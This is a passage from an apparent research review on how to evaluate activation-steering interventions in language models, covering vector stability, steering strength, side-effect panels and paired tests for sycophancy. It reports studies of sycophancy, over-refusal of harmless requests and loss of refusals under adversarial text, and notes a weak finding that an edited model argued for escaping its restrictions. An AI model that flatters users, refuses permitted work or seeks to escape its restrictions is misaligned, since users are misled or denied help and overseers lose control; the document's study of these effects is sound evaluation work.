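Bamdad checked the formality vectors for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B on 90 per cent subsets of the data and got cosines of 0.97 and 0.83. Those vectors come from the main axis of variation in the differences, not from their average, so the noise figures apply only roughly. Both cosines are still weaker evidence than they seem, because the samples overlap.

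Splitting the examples into two halves that share nothing avoids this problem, since pure noise then gives a cosine near zero. The result also shows how good the full vector is. If every pair of examples contains the same underlying direction plus independent noise, and the two halves have a cosine of r, the full vector's cosine with the underlying direction is about

√(2r / (1 + r))

Halves that agree at only 0.5 therefore still give a full vector with a cosine of about 0.82.

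What the halves share besides individual examples also matters. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions for a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, and compared those from one half of the speakers with those from the other. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprise" had 0.60, so the "angry" direction was nearly as close to a different emotion as to its own. For "sad", the gap between its cosine with itself and with the nearest other emotion was 0.58. The size of this gap distinguished the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't.

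*The Geometric Canary* (2026) gives broader evidence that stability matters. It measured how stable models' internal representations were on one dataset and the effect of steering on another, and found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between the two across models.

#### When a stable vector is still unreliable

A stable vector can still be a poor summary of the examples behind it. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most of them, a vector built from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector built from all 500 pairs. Pure noise would have given about 0.45, so these vectors were mostly reproducible. But steering moved about a third of the test items the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

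Two properties of the construction data predicted which vectors would be unreliable. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences that it averages. The other was how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it:

d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average positions along the steering direction, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Vectors that scored higher on either measure had larger effects and moved fewer items the wrong way. An evaluator can calculate both measures before steering.

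Braun tried seven ways of writing the construction prompts, but none solved the problem. The resulting directions differed noticeably, yet the results were similar. This suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. If so, collecting more examples won't help much.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to disagree with Braun. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found no relation between how well separated the examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045). But they measured separation as the raw difference between the two groups, whereas d' divides that difference by the spread within them. A modest relation also remains possible, because with only 50 behaviours the 95 per cent interval for their correlation is wide (about −0.32 to 0.24).

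### Models that recover during an answer

A result can also be weak because the model responds to a working vector and then recovers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five models. The researchers asked 38 questions that called for an explanation, such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated feature, such as one representing human body positions, at every token of the answer.

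The study excluded features that the question would have activated anyway, and set the intervention strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. The headline rate is the share of all answers in which the tested model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

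This rate was 3.8 per cent of 4,877 answers for Llama-3.3-70B and below 1 per cent for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Recovery was most common just below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering garbled the text.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering itself to restart, since reading its own off-topic text seems to be enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering on the same questions.

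The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 for text with no opening. The on-topic context therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

Recovery at a rate of 3.8 per cent can't explain a flat average. Even if every successful restart completely cancelled the effect of steering, the average effect would fall by only about 4 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because the judge counted only explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but they dropped it because it gave much higher ratings than a human did.

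Scoring the beginning and end of each answer separately would show whether the model recovered from the intervention or the vector was too noisy to have an effect. If the model recovered, the beginning would be altered and the end would be back to normal, whereas an ineffective vector would leave both parts unchanged.

### Relative strength

A working vector can still fail at the wrong strength, and the raw coefficient α is a poor measure of strength. The typical length of activations varies by layer and model, so the same addition can be trivial in one place and overwhelming in another. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same set of coefficients was about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24 of a small model as at layer 22, and the text generated with steering at layer 24 collapsed.

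Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the relative size of the push:

η = |α| m / r

Here m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. An η of 0.1 means the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also uses relative scaling, but at each token it scales the added vector to the length of the activation being modified.

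The strength of an intervention also depends on the unit of α. *FearCaut-Qwen* measures α in multiples of the emotion direction's length, which ranged from 33 to 59, while the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391. An α of 0.5 therefore added a vector about 7 per cent as long as the average activation. If α were measured in multiples of the activation's length, 0.5 would add a vector 50 per cent as long.

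Interventions of equal relative size can have different effects. Raj steered at seven depths with the relative size, η, fixed at 0.20, and measured the shift in behaviours other than the one steered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was about 0.036 at 42 per cent of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Relative size makes strengths easier to compare, but each model and layer still needs its own test.

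### The response curve

A response curve plots the effect of steering against its strength. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the intended trait usually strengthened at first and then weakened, while the answers became less coherent and relevant throughout. For one persona, building the vector from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

How the effect changes with strength also depends on the model. Bamdad found that formality in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055, then fell as the text broke down. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising until the text broke down, and the best usable strength was 0.197. Someone who tested both models at Qwen's best strength would underestimate how far Llama can be steered.

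An intervention should be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that the model's text becomes incoherent, and an evaluator needs a rule for setting the upper limit. *FearCaut-Qwen* required the steered model to keep at least 85 per cent of its baseline accuracy at recognising emotions, and to name the steered emotion in no more than 80 per cent of its answers. These limits exclude a model that answers "fear" to everything. No tested strength met both requirements for sadness, but the weakest was 0.5, so there may be a usable range below that.

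Raj looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three capability tests within a fixed limit. He steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models, for a total of 56 cases. Not steering at all was the best choice in 32 cases when the limit was one percentage point, but in only one case when it was three points.

Whether a steering strength passes the one-point limit depends partly on the number of test questions. Raj required the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes 5 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the strength fails despite being harmless, because the interval extends to about −1.1 points.

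Testing an intervention at a single strength can mislead. Suppose two models each agree with mistaken users on 60 per cent of two-option questions, and both respond in the same way to a given η, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations. Agreement falls to 40 per cent at η = 0.1, and from η = 0.2 the text is garbled and the choices are random. The steering vector has length one before scaling, and typical activations have length 100 in model A and 400 in model B.

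| Coefficient | Model A: η | Model A: agreement | Model B: η | Model B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.025 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 50% (garbled) | 0.05 | 57% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 50% (garbled) | 0.10 | 40% |

Models A and B respond identically to steering, but comparing them at a coefficient of 10, 20 or 40 gives the wrong result. At 10, model B seems to resist steering, and at 40 it seems easier to steer than model A. At 20, model A seems to respond moderately and model B hardly at all, but model A is broken and model B needs stronger steering. To see that the models respond identically, the evaluator has to test several strengths on each one and report η and coherence beside every score.

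## Choosing the behaviours to measure besides the target

If an intervention passes the delivery checks but the target score doesn't change, only the panel of other behaviours can show whether the intervention was null or off-target. A panel can detect changes only in the behaviours it measures, so "null" always means null on a particular panel. Finding no change on one arithmetic test is much weaker evidence that an intervention did nothing than finding no change across 50 varied behaviours.

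### Unrelated abilities, close behaviours and shifted prompts

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when the prompts change, for example when they contain misleading or adversarial text. The table shows how the paper applied this scheme in two experiments.

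| | Reducing over-refusal | Increasing faithfulness to a supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | Following the text when it contradicts what the model learned in training |
| **Unrelated abilities** | General knowledge, mathematics, fluency | General knowledge, mathematics, fluency |
| **Close behaviour** | Refusing harmful requests | Answering from memory when there is no text |
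| **Close behaviour, shifted prompts** | Refusing harmful requests that come with adversarial text | Answering from memory when the text is irrelevant |

Most earlier work went no further than testing unrelated abilities. Of the 12 steering papers that Goyal and Daumé list, eight tested fluency or benchmark performance, two tested a behaviour close to the target (one of them only partly), and none tested such a behaviour under shifted prompts.

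Over-refusal is a side effect of safety training in which a model refuses harmless requests. It might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On test prompts from the same source as the training examples, the share of harmless requests that the model answered rose by 4 to 32 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell significantly in only one combination. Changes in safety on plain harmful requests ranged from −10 to +5 points, and most were not significant.

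When the harmful requests came with adversarial text, safety fell in all 20 combinations, usually by more than on the plain requests. Without this test, an evaluator would have concluded that most of these vectors changed the target behaviour and nothing else.

The plain harmful requests were also a lenient test because Goyal and Daumé chose each vector's strength to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. Before the final test, this had already eliminated most settings that damaged ordinary refusals. A panel should therefore include some behaviours that were not used to build or tune the intervention.

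In the faithfulness experiment, the irrelevant text was on the same topic as the question but did not answer it. For example, the model had to say who won a college basketball championship in 1994 after reading who won in 1996. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector.

| Model | Text contradicts memory | General knowledge | No text | Irrelevant text |
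|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 55 → 62 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 62 → 60 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 49 → 44 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 29 → 24 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The last column of scores shows that the steered models had become much easier to distract, although the first three columns suggest a success with few side effects. The training examples probably explain this. Each contained either a text with the required answer or no text at all, so "follow any text" fitted them as well as "follow the text if it answers the question".

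The same scheme works for the sycophancy vector in the opening example. Mathematics and general knowledge are abilities unrelated to sycophancy. Close behaviours include praising the user, accepting a valid correction and expressing uncertainty. For shifted prompts, the same questions could come late in a long conversation or from an angry user.

### Where side effects tend to appear

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a wider panel of 18 datasets in nine areas, which they first released as *SteeringControl*. They used five methods to steer three models, aiming to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal, and then measured everything else. They call the unintended changes entanglement and summarise them as

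entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target's area.

Squaring the changes prevents rises and falls from cancelling, as they can in SteerScope's composite, but it also removes the sign and counts random variation as entanglement. Like that composite, the result can't distinguish a change spread across many datasets from one concentrated in a few. With 16 datasets, entanglement is 10 if every dataset changes by 10 points, and also if one changes by 40 points and the rest don't change.

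Siu and colleagues divide the gain on the target by the room left for improvement, but they keep entanglement in raw points. If a model already scores 99 per cent on a dataset, dividing by the one point left would make a one-point rise look as large as a rise from 0 to 100 on another dataset.

Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, and in moral and political judgements. Entanglement in these areas was above 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 for the other two models. Papers that test only fluency and benchmark performance are therefore testing the areas where side effects are least likely.

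Some of the changes would have been hard to guess. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left by up to 28 points and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right by up to 25. Averaging over the models would have hidden much of this. Two methods both reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsupported claims, but one made the model contradict a supplied text less often and the other more often. Finding no side effects from one vector is therefore weak evidence that another vector with the same target has none.

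### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In their study of side effects, Ong and colleagues used a much larger panel of 67 behaviours, covering general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each vector, they first found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact. They then steered at five evenly spaced strengths within it, using 16 prompts from each of six sets and generating four answers per prompt at each strength. The judge's ratings gave 20 scores per prompt for each behaviour, and the researchers fitted a straight line to these scores against steering strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts is M, and the reported effect is

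Δ = wM

where w is the width of the vector's range. Δ is the expected change in a behaviour's score from the lowest usable strength to the highest.

A slope combines evidence from all five strengths, but it misses a behaviour that rises at both ends of the range. The researchers tested for curvature and rejected a straight line for 12 to 23 per cent of prompts, against 5 per cent expected by chance. Most of the curves were slight, so slopes are a reasonable summary here.

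In 33 to 50 per cent of pairs, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other, after correction for the number of tests. The smallest effect the study could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on the four-point scale, about half the median significant effect of 0.20 to 0.25. Every panel should report this detection limit, because smaller effects can easily go unnoticed. The number of side effects varied widely. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

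Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that arbitrary disturbances to the model don't cause the couplings. But the control covered only six combinations and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of measured effects.

#### One change counted many times

A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the effects on all three models. Vectors at the elaborate end increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together, and reduced short, punchy answers.

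The pattern seems to come mostly from steering rather than from the judge being unable to tell these behaviours apart. When Ong and colleagues analysed the judge's scores for unsteered answers, the main pattern explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. Answer length explained at most 19 per cent of the measured couplings.

If a panel includes 20 measures of elaboration, one change can look like 20 side effects. But a single measure of elaboration can't replace the whole panel, because about half of the significant couplings stayed largely the same without the elaboration pattern. On the two Gemma models, most of the effect on the core safety behaviours was also outside that pattern.

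Some behaviours respond to almost any vector. On Gemma-3-4B, six of the nine strongest couplings were changes in initiative or in the use of examples. Across the models, the behaviour measured explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in effect size, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for the vector used. Sensitive behaviours like these are worth including in every panel as a general check for side effects, alongside behaviours close to the target.

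The judge's scores for initiative may still differ from a person's. One of the researchers rated at least 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings a language model drafted and without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. It passed the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours, and initiative was not one of them.

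### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring a large panel of behaviours takes work. A common shortcut is to calculate the cosine similarity between the new vector and the vector for a behaviour the evaluator wants to protect, such as refusal. If the two vectors are nearly at right angles, the evaluator assumes that the new one is safe.

The cosine between two steering vectors fails to predict side effects partly because these effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same in both directions, so when the two effects have opposite signs, it must predict one of the signs wrongly. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs.

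Even without opposite signs, cosine similarity predicted couplings poorly. It explained at most 19 per cent of their variance, and the best variant explained 23 per cent. Similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that can differ in the two directions. It needs only unsteered answers, about 1,300 to 2,000 per model.

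1. Record the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five steps later.
2. Fit a linear map, W, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour, fit a linear probe, r, that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. Pass the steering vector v through the map and take the dot product of Wv with r. The sign of the result is the forecast direction, and its size is used to rank the behaviours.

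For behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9.

Among the tenth of effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58 per cent. Cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75 per cent of its own top tenth, and a comparison on matched cases found no significant difference between it and the forecast. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

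The forecast was also worse at finding the largest effects than simply ranking behaviours by how much they usually change. It can help an evaluator decide what to test first, but it gets the direction wrong in more than a fifth of its strongest predictions, so it can't show that a vector is safe.

### Giving a behaviour room to change

A score can stay flat because the prompts never gave the behaviour a chance to appear. Mathematics questions won't show whether a model has become less empathetic, and simple factual questions won't show whether it refuses more often.

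The six prompt sets in the 67-behaviour study are designed to let a behaviour appear without naming it. "Book me a flight." leaves out the details, so the model has a reason to ask for them. A furious message about an app that keeps crashing gives it an occasion for empathy. A prompt for measuring refusal makes refusing a reasonable option but doesn't ask for it.

As a positive control for the panel, they also checked that steering towards a behaviour changed that behaviour's score on the candidate prompts. If no working vector exists, an evaluator could instead instruct the unsteered model to show the behaviour. If the behaviour's score doesn't rise, the test is unlikely to detect a side effect on it.

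Averaging across prompt sets can dilute an effect. Suppose a vector lowers empathy by 0.6 points, but only with angry customers, who appear in one of six equally large sets. The average effect is then 0.1 points, about the smallest that Ong and colleagues could detect. Scoring each set separately would show the effect more clearly, although each score would rest on fewer prompts.

A low baseline can also hide damage, as may have happened with the smaller model in SteerScope. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, the unsteered Gemma-2-2B scored zero on a mathematics test because it ignored the required answer format, so every method showed a change of zero, whatever it had done to the model's mathematics. More lenient marking found similar performance with and without steering, but the original scores could not have shown this.

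A low baseline can make serious damage look mild, even when it is above zero. With irrelevant text, Gemma-2-2B fell 13 points from a baseline of 14 per cent, losing nearly all of its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell 21 points but lost less than half of its accuracy. Comparing only the point drops would make Gemma seem more robust.

The opposite problem arises when there is little room for improvement. The models in *SteeringSafety* complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests before steering, so the test could hardly have shown any increase in safety. An evaluator should record each baseline score before steering and note which way it can move.

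The choice of prompts can make damage look like an improvement. Goyal and Daumé measured fluency on ordinary requests, because a model that answers every sensitive request with the same short refusal can appear highly fluent.

### Searching for changes that nobody listed

Even a panel of 67 behaviours includes only those that someone thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the text that a base model and a changed model write. Its pipeline compares the two models in the following steps.

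1. **Group the prompts.** Each group, or context, contains prompts on a similar subject. The study used 135 groups of statements about personality and values, 50 groups of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and 15 groups of questions that invite common misconceptions.
2. **Generate aligned answers.** Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, so differences between the prompts can't explain differences in the text.
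3. **Propose a difference.** For each context, a language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how they differ.
4. **Test the description.** A second language model receives the description and one answer to a new prompt, without the name of the model that wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the base model rather than the changed one.
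5. **Check the scores.** The AUC is the probability that a random answer from the base model scores higher than a random answer from the changed model. Guessing gives 0.5. A description passes if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after correction for the number of descriptions.
6. **Summarise.** A language model groups the descriptions that passed into themes.

The researchers also test each description on answers from other contexts, which shows whether the difference is general or confined to one subject.

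#### Recovering known changes

To test whether the pipeline finds real changes, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism, and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. They ran this comparison four times for each of 36 traits, using 35 contexts about other traits.

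In every run, at least one description named the hidden trait. An average of 65 per cent of the contexts produced such a description, ranging from 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88 per cent for a desire to influence the world. A language model judged which descriptions matched the trait, and its judgements agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

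These were overt changes, and one match among 35 contexts is a lenient criterion for success. Nearly all the descriptions that missed the trait still passed the statistical test, with an average AUC of 0.90. A description that passes therefore helps to tell the models apart, but it may not correctly identify what changed.

#### Three real interventions

The researchers then ran the pipeline on three models that others might use or build. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

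| Intervention | Personality and values (135) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama-3-8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

Training on reasoning had the broadest effects. As expected, the new model worked through questions step by step. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without personal goals, though the training was not intended to change either behaviour.

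The fact edits were meant to be narrow, but the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone lived. The model also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires or clinical assessments, perhaps because the edits used a question format.

A fixed test on the same personality statements detected almost none of these changes. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word, and they shifted by only about 0.015 on average. The model agreed with the statements about as much as before, even though it wrote different things about them.

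With the Harry Potter intervention, the result depended on the prompts. The statements about personality and values revealed no difference, and used alone they would have suggested a null result on the panel. But on the unfinished sentences, the changed model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or made factual errors. The effect was mild, and no description had an AUC above 0.644.

### Combining open search with a fixed panel

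Open search is fairly cheap. The language models that propose and test descriptions cost about $0.09 per description, or $18 for all 200 contexts. The evaluator must also generate between 16,000 and 82,000 answers for each set of prompts. The 67-behaviour panel needs 1,920 answers per vector, but a judge must rate each one 67 times.

The main drawback is the risk of false alarms. The statistical correction aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5 per cent, or about five of the 108 descriptions in the table's largest entry. But the correction covers only claims that the two models are distinguishable. Descriptions often combine several differences, and a description can pass the test with only one accurate clause.

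For example, according to one description, the fact-edited model argued more often for escaping its restrictions. That description's AUC was only 0.584, and the second language model may have relied on some other difference that the description mentioned. The summary of themes also includes a broader claim of general "ethical drift", but the pipeline doesn't test the themes.

Results also depend on which model tests the descriptions. For the fact edits, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with the main testing model, but only 14 and 17 passed with two alternatives. With all three models, training on reasoning had the largest effects and the Harry Potter intervention the smallest. The broad comparison is therefore more reliable than any individual finding. Running the pipeline on two batches of answers from the same unchanged model would show how many descriptions pass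 when there is no real difference.

Open search is also likely to miss rare changes. Suppose an intervention makes one answer in ten unmistakably different and leaves the other nine as they were. Even a perfect description then has an AUC of only

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Detecting this with 80 per cent power at a strict threshold for 135 tests would take about 2,400 judgements, by the approximation that Pope and colleagues use for planning. They used 120 to 400 per description for the real interventions. The answers were also at most 112 tokens long, so the search couldn't find changes that appear only later in a reply.

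A fixed panel can be better at catching rare behaviours because its prompts can be chosen to elicit them often. The loss of safety that Goyal and Daumé found under adversarial text would hardly show up in answers to ordinary questions. A panel also gives scores that others can reproduce and compare between interventions. But it would have missed the edited model's sudden tendency to bring up Albania, since nobody would have included that topic in advance.

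The two methods work best in sequence. An evaluator can search one set of answers for unexpected changes, add the most important ones to the panel, and measure them on new prompts. Each new item should measure only one change. For the fact-edited model, one item could measure how often it turns a conversation into a questionnaire, and another how often it defends deception. If only the first rate changes, the "ethical drift" was probably a false alarm.

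## Paired test items that separate the intended change from a similar one

A target score can rise because the model has learned a different behaviour that earns the same points. Sycophancy tests usually show the model a user who holds a mistaken belief and count how often it still gives the right answer. A model that contradicts every user would score very well on such a test.

To catch this, the evaluator writes a second version of each item, on which the intended change and the rival habit would produce different results. In a sycophancy test, the user in the second version is right. For example, two users ask for the capital of Australia, and one believes it is Sydney while the other believes it is Canberra. The table shows the answers of three invented models.

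| Model | Mistaken user ("Sydney") | Correct user ("Canberra") |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged, still sycophantic** | Sydney (wrong) | Canberra (right) |
| **Corrective** | Canberra (right) | Canberra (right) |
| **Contrarian** | Canberra (right) | Sydney (wrong) |

The corrective and contrarian models give the mistaken user the same answer, so adding more mistaken users would never separate them, but adding a single correct user does. The mistaken-user and correct-user versions need separate scores, because an average would give the unchanged and contrarian models the same mark, one right answer out of two. Goyal and Daumé used the same logic when they paired harmless requests that sound dangerous with harmful ones.

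### Mistaken and correct users in practice

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, ran this test on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using vectors built to reduce sycophancy. For each of 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, they wrote one prompt with a mistaken user and one with a correct user. The choice score compares complete responses, and the continuation score compares a right and a wrong continuation, adjusted for length. They decided in advance that the lower 99 per cent confidence bound for the change in the correct-user score could be no lower than −0.10.

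Both scores improved for both models when the user was mistaken, so a study that tested only mistaken users would have reported four successes. Only Qwen's choice score also passed the test with correct users. In that test, Qwen's continuation score fell by 0.13, and DeepSeek's choice and continuation scores fell by 0.29 and 0.13. DeepSeek's choice score rose by 0.31 with mistaken users, about as much as it fell with correct ones, which is what a general habit of opposing the user would produce.

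Even the one pass was modest. The vector raised Qwen's choice score, meaning that the model favoured right answers more strongly, but the number of mistaken users who got the right answer went from 51 to 50 out of 64.

The examples used to build the vectors may explain the contrarian pattern. In every pair, the desired answer began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes", so "say no" fitted the examples just as well as "correct the user's mistake". Varying the opening words would have removed this shortcut.

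Luo and colleagues also reversed the vectors. On an earlier set of 128 sycophancy questions, Qwen's vector changed the score by +4.23 and its reverse changed it by −3.90, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance to the model raises the score. But a contrarian vector would give the same result when the user is mistaken, because its reverse is deferential. Reversal is more informative when tested on both halves of the pair, where a corrective vector should raise both scores and its reverse should lower both. Only Qwen's choice score met this requirement.

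#### What the models wrote

Three people then rated the models' written answers to the same prompts. The table shows the change in the share of answers that gave the correct fact, with the lower 99 per cent confidence bound in brackets.

| Model | Mistaken user | Correct user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.172 (0.047) | +0.031 (−0.063) | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.016 (−0.094) | 0.000 (0.000) | Fail |

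A model needed a bound above zero with mistaken users and above −0.10 with correct users to pass. DeepSeek gave the right fact to 11 more mistaken users and two more correct users. Qwen gave it to only one more mistaken user.

These results are the opposite of the choice scores, where Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed. DeepSeek's probabilities shifted towards opposing the user without making its written answers to correct users any worse. The written answers matter more to people using the model, but nearly all of them hit a limit of 64 tokens, and longer replies might have ended differently. Qwen may have had little room to improve, because about 83 per cent of all the rated answers, from both models and all conditions, were already correct.

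Luo and colleagues needed the raters because the language model they also tried as a judge agreed with the raters too poorly to meet the standard they had set beforehand.

#### Partial contrarians

A paired test can also show that an intervention caused both the intended change and a similar one. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposing statements on each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Agreement with true statements should have stayed the same if the vector affected only sycophancy, but fallen as much as agreement with false ones if it caused general disagreement.

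Steering cut agreement by 89 per cent on topics where the model had agreed with both sides and by 14 per cent on true statements, though agreement was at similar levels before steering. The vector therefore mostly reduced sycophancy but also made the model somewhat contrarian. The flat-Earth half of the pair could not have shown this, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with such false statements.

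The size of the side effect depended on the prompt. At half the strength, the vector reduced agreement with true statements by 3 per cent under a prompt to talk like a friend, and from 100 to 70 per cent under a neutral prompt.

### Models that stop changing their minds

A model whose answers didn't depend on what users said would pass the test with mistaken and correct users, because it would answer "Canberra" to both, as the corrective model does. But its answer also wouldn't change when a user gave good evidence that it was wrong. Detecting this requires a different pair, in which one user objects to a right answer without giving a reason and another offers evidence against a wrong one.

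In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test models they had trained to keep correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama-3.1-8B give in to unsupported pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, which would look like a success if nothing else were measured. But it also made the model correct its mistakes 53.7 points less often when it received a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same evidence as a personal belief.

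The training reduced yielding on all four datasets for three of the four models, and Ma and colleagues count a trade-off on three datasets for each. Their count includes some small changes. One trade-off consists of a 3.0-point fall with one kind of evidence and a 0.1-point rise with the other. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Llama-3.1-8B improved at both resisting pressure and using evidence on another dataset.

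Steering can have the same effect. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions and then told it, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Steering didn't change the model's accuracy, but it cut the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero and the share of wrong answers that it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

This experiment required an immediate answer, which may exaggerate the link between the two behaviours. Without steering, the same model corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers when it had 96 tokens to reply and 43.2 per cent when it had 1,024. Lee didn't test the vector on Qwen3-4B with full replies, where it might do less harm.

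Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user and one suggested by a reliable source, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21 per cent of the time against 78 per cent). It also adopted the reliable source's answer much less often (27 per cent against 98 per cent), so the first difference alone doesn't show that Opus is less sycophantic. Differences in the two models' initial confidence could explain part of this gap, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, with and without instructions against sycophancy. The instructions reduced deference to both users and reliable sources, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

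An intervention against sycophancy can also make a model hedge, so that it no longer endorses the user's mistake but doesn't correct it either. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy turned about a fifth of the correct answers from DeepSeek and Doubao into uncertain ones when their reasoning was switched off. A test needs to count right, wrong and uncertain answers separately to detect this.

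An intervention can pass this kind of test. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far a model's agreement shifts between wording that favours a claim and wording that favours the opposite. When asked to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, models showed almost no sycophancy and still responded to real evidence.

### Comparing directions instead of behaviour

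Evaluators also use cosine similarity to test rival explanations, although it predicted side effects poorly in the 67-behaviour study. They fit a direction to the rival behaviour, and if its cosine similarity with the steering vector is near zero, they treat that as evidence against that explanation.

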